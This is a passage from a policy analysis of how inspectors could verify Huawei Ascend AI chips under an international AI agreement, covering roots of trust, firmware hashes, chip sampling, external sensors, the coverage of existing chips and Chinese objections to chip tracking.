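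But a dedicated module does not guarantee security. One of the experts said that researchers had broken every such module they had been able to examine. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel TPM that had a high security certification. Huawei's certificates for the Ascend boot firmware therefore cannot replace a physical test of the chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware does not need to resist every attack, as long as attacks leave evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals in a similar way. Someone could remove a recording device from a memory slot before an inspection, so a seal or camera would have to cover the whole server.

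Sakurai proposes that a trusted organisation certify the ID of each processor it guards. A verifier would then reject reports from any other machine, even those with a valid manufacturer's signature. The check added about 5 milliseconds in his tests. On Arm's platform it uses the instance ID, which virtCCA also reports, but Sakurai tested the Arm version only in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

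This scheme assumes that the organisation guarding the machine is honest, but in an inspection that organisation is the one being inspected. An inspectorate could issue the certificates instead, after sealing the servers. It would still need a separate way to identify the Ascend cards.

### A second root of trust

Some Chinese developers also consider one manufacturer's root of trust insufficient. In *CCxTrust*, a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024) object that users of confidential virtual machines have to depend on the manufacturer's root certificate. They combine an AMD processor's report with one from a TPM and let the user control the certificate authority. CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes a similar system in production on processors from the Chinese company Hygon.

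A rival state could make the same argument about Huawei. An Atlas server could contain another manufacturer's TPM, with a certificate from an authority that both governments accept, but the server's reports would still depend on measurements from Huawei's firmware.

A second root of trust inside the NPU would be more useful but would require a new chip. Open-source designs for such components exist, but Baker and colleagues warn that an inspector would have to confirm that the component controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy.

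Another option, which Baker and colleagues suggest, is to revoke the manufacturer's signing key and give the verifier its authority to approve firmware. Chips already sold permanently store a hash of Huawei's root key, which would limit this. Huawei could sign firmware that requires later versions to carry an inspectorate's signature as well, but the inspectorate would need assurance that the chip could never return to firmware without that requirement.

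### Source code, sampled chips and outside sensors

Published firmware hashes would let an inspector check that every data centre ran the same version. Huawei would then find it harder to give one favoured customer a special version, though the hashes would not reveal what the firmware did.

Reproducible builds would close part of this gap. Huawei would publish the source code and build instructions, and anyone who followed them would get a file identical to the official one, apart from the signature. Reviewers could then study the source knowing it produced the firmware with the approved hash. They could still miss a well-hidden flaw, and the hardware could still misreport which firmware it had loaded.

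If Huawei refused to publish its code, the two sides could create the expected hashes together. Baker and colleagues suggest simulating an approved start-up inside a confidential computing system, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. The two sides would first need a computer they both trusted.

*Joint inspection of sampled chips* would check the hardware itself. A laboratory removes a chip's layers one at a time, images them with an electron microscope and compares them with the declared design. This destroys the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so laboratories could save time by examining different layers on different chips, or by examining only the security module.

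The sample size depends on how Huawei might cheat. If 1 per cent of chips had altered circuits, a random sample of 300 would include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If Huawei put the same backdoor in every chip, any sample would contain it, but reviewers would have to recognise it in a design that Huawei presented as correct. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes that states evaluate each other's designs as well as test finished chips. Huawei might refuse a design evaluation because its designs are trade secrets.

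Sensors outside the chip would not depend on Huawei's keys. Inspectors could measure electricity use or tap the cables between servers, and the same sensors could monitor both Ascend and Nvidia chips. According to Baker and colleagues, some of these sensors could be added to existing machines.

A network tap has to discard most of the data it receives, because one connection running at 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. Encryption is a bigger obstacle. The owner could disclose the keys to a jointly guarded computer or turn encryption off, but customers might object to either.

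The owner would also worry that a foreign sensor might be a spying device. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides examine, with strict limits on the data leaving the building. For verification, these sensors could provide stronger evidence than Huawei's signed reports, which would serve as a cross-check.

### Chips already in use

A remedy that works only on new Ascend servers would leave many machines unmonitored. Huawei sells the TrustZone kit and virtCCA only as options for certain Kunpeng hosts. A function in the NPU's firmware could also cover servers with Intel hosts, but older chips may lack the hardware it needs.

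*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the value of monitoring chips depends on how much of the total stock it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which 1.12 million belong to owners in China and another 3.36 million to smaller companies or unknown owners.

If monitoring covered 95 per cent of the chips in China, the remaining 56,000 could complete the 70-billion-parameter training run described earlier in under 11 days. This assumes that each performs like one of the two chips on a 910C card at 35 per cent utilisation. The real stock is a mixture of chips, so the estimate is rough.

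A Huawei-signed update could add reporting functions to an older NPU, but it could not add a missing security circuit. If the factory did not give each chip a unique secret, software could create a key later, but that key would still need careful enrolment.

Replacing unsuitable chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing 1.12 million would cost about $34 billion.

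New hardware would also take years to spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, followed by another 4 years for wide deployment. If work began now, the controls would be widely deployed some time between 2032 and 2034. An earlier agreement would have to rely on outside sensors, physical inspections and switching off chips that inspectors could not check. Koopmanschap and Barten say outside sensors might cover chips without built-in security, but leave open whether they would work in every case.

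### What China and Huawei might accept

China has already objected to the idea of a foreign company tracking chips on its territory. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 AI chips. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). The regulator cited laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and asked Nvidia for an explanation with supporting documents.

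Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) linked the summons to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors that would allow remote access or control. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that, five days after the summons, a senior US official said Washington was exploring better location tracking for chips.

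In April 2026, China's Commerce Ministry opposed a group of American export-control bills and accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, according to CGTN's *China warns against US export control bills, vows to protect firms' interests* (2026). This is further evidence that Beijing rejects one-sided American controls, but it only weakly indicates how Beijing would view reporting under a treaty it had negotiated.

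China has not treated remote attestation itself as unacceptable. Huawei published its white paper seven weeks after the summons and promoted remote reports of a chip's identity and security status as a benefit to customers. The company also cites a global AI governance plan from the 2025 World AI Conference, which calls for work on ways to trace AI services. Beijing may care less about whether a chip can report than about who receives the report and whether the recipient can disable the chip.

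Huawei has commercial reasons to continue. In the white paper, Huawei argues that whether a company can show that its computing systems comply with rules can affect its share price, insurance premiums and borrowing costs. It says some national regulators already require audits to cover the integrity of algorithms and logs. It also complains that outsiders have no effective way to check a traditional cloud provider's privacy promises. Attestation could help Huawei win over banks and hospitals that would otherwise choose Nvidia.

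Foreign customers could push Huawei to publish its report format, root certificates and firmware hashes, which an inspector would also need. They would have less reason to demand a list of every chip made, and many would oppose reporting their workloads to a government. Huawei could also lose sales if buyers saw its chips as tracking devices. Nvidia faced a similar risk from the Chinese regulator's complaint.

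Under the reciprocal agreement that Baker and colleagues describe, China and the United States would install the same jointly examined sensors, so each country's inspectors could check the other's data centres. The American bills would not give China that ability. Huizenga's amendment, for example, would require exported chips to reveal illegal diversion to "destinations of concern", which would give China no information about American computing.
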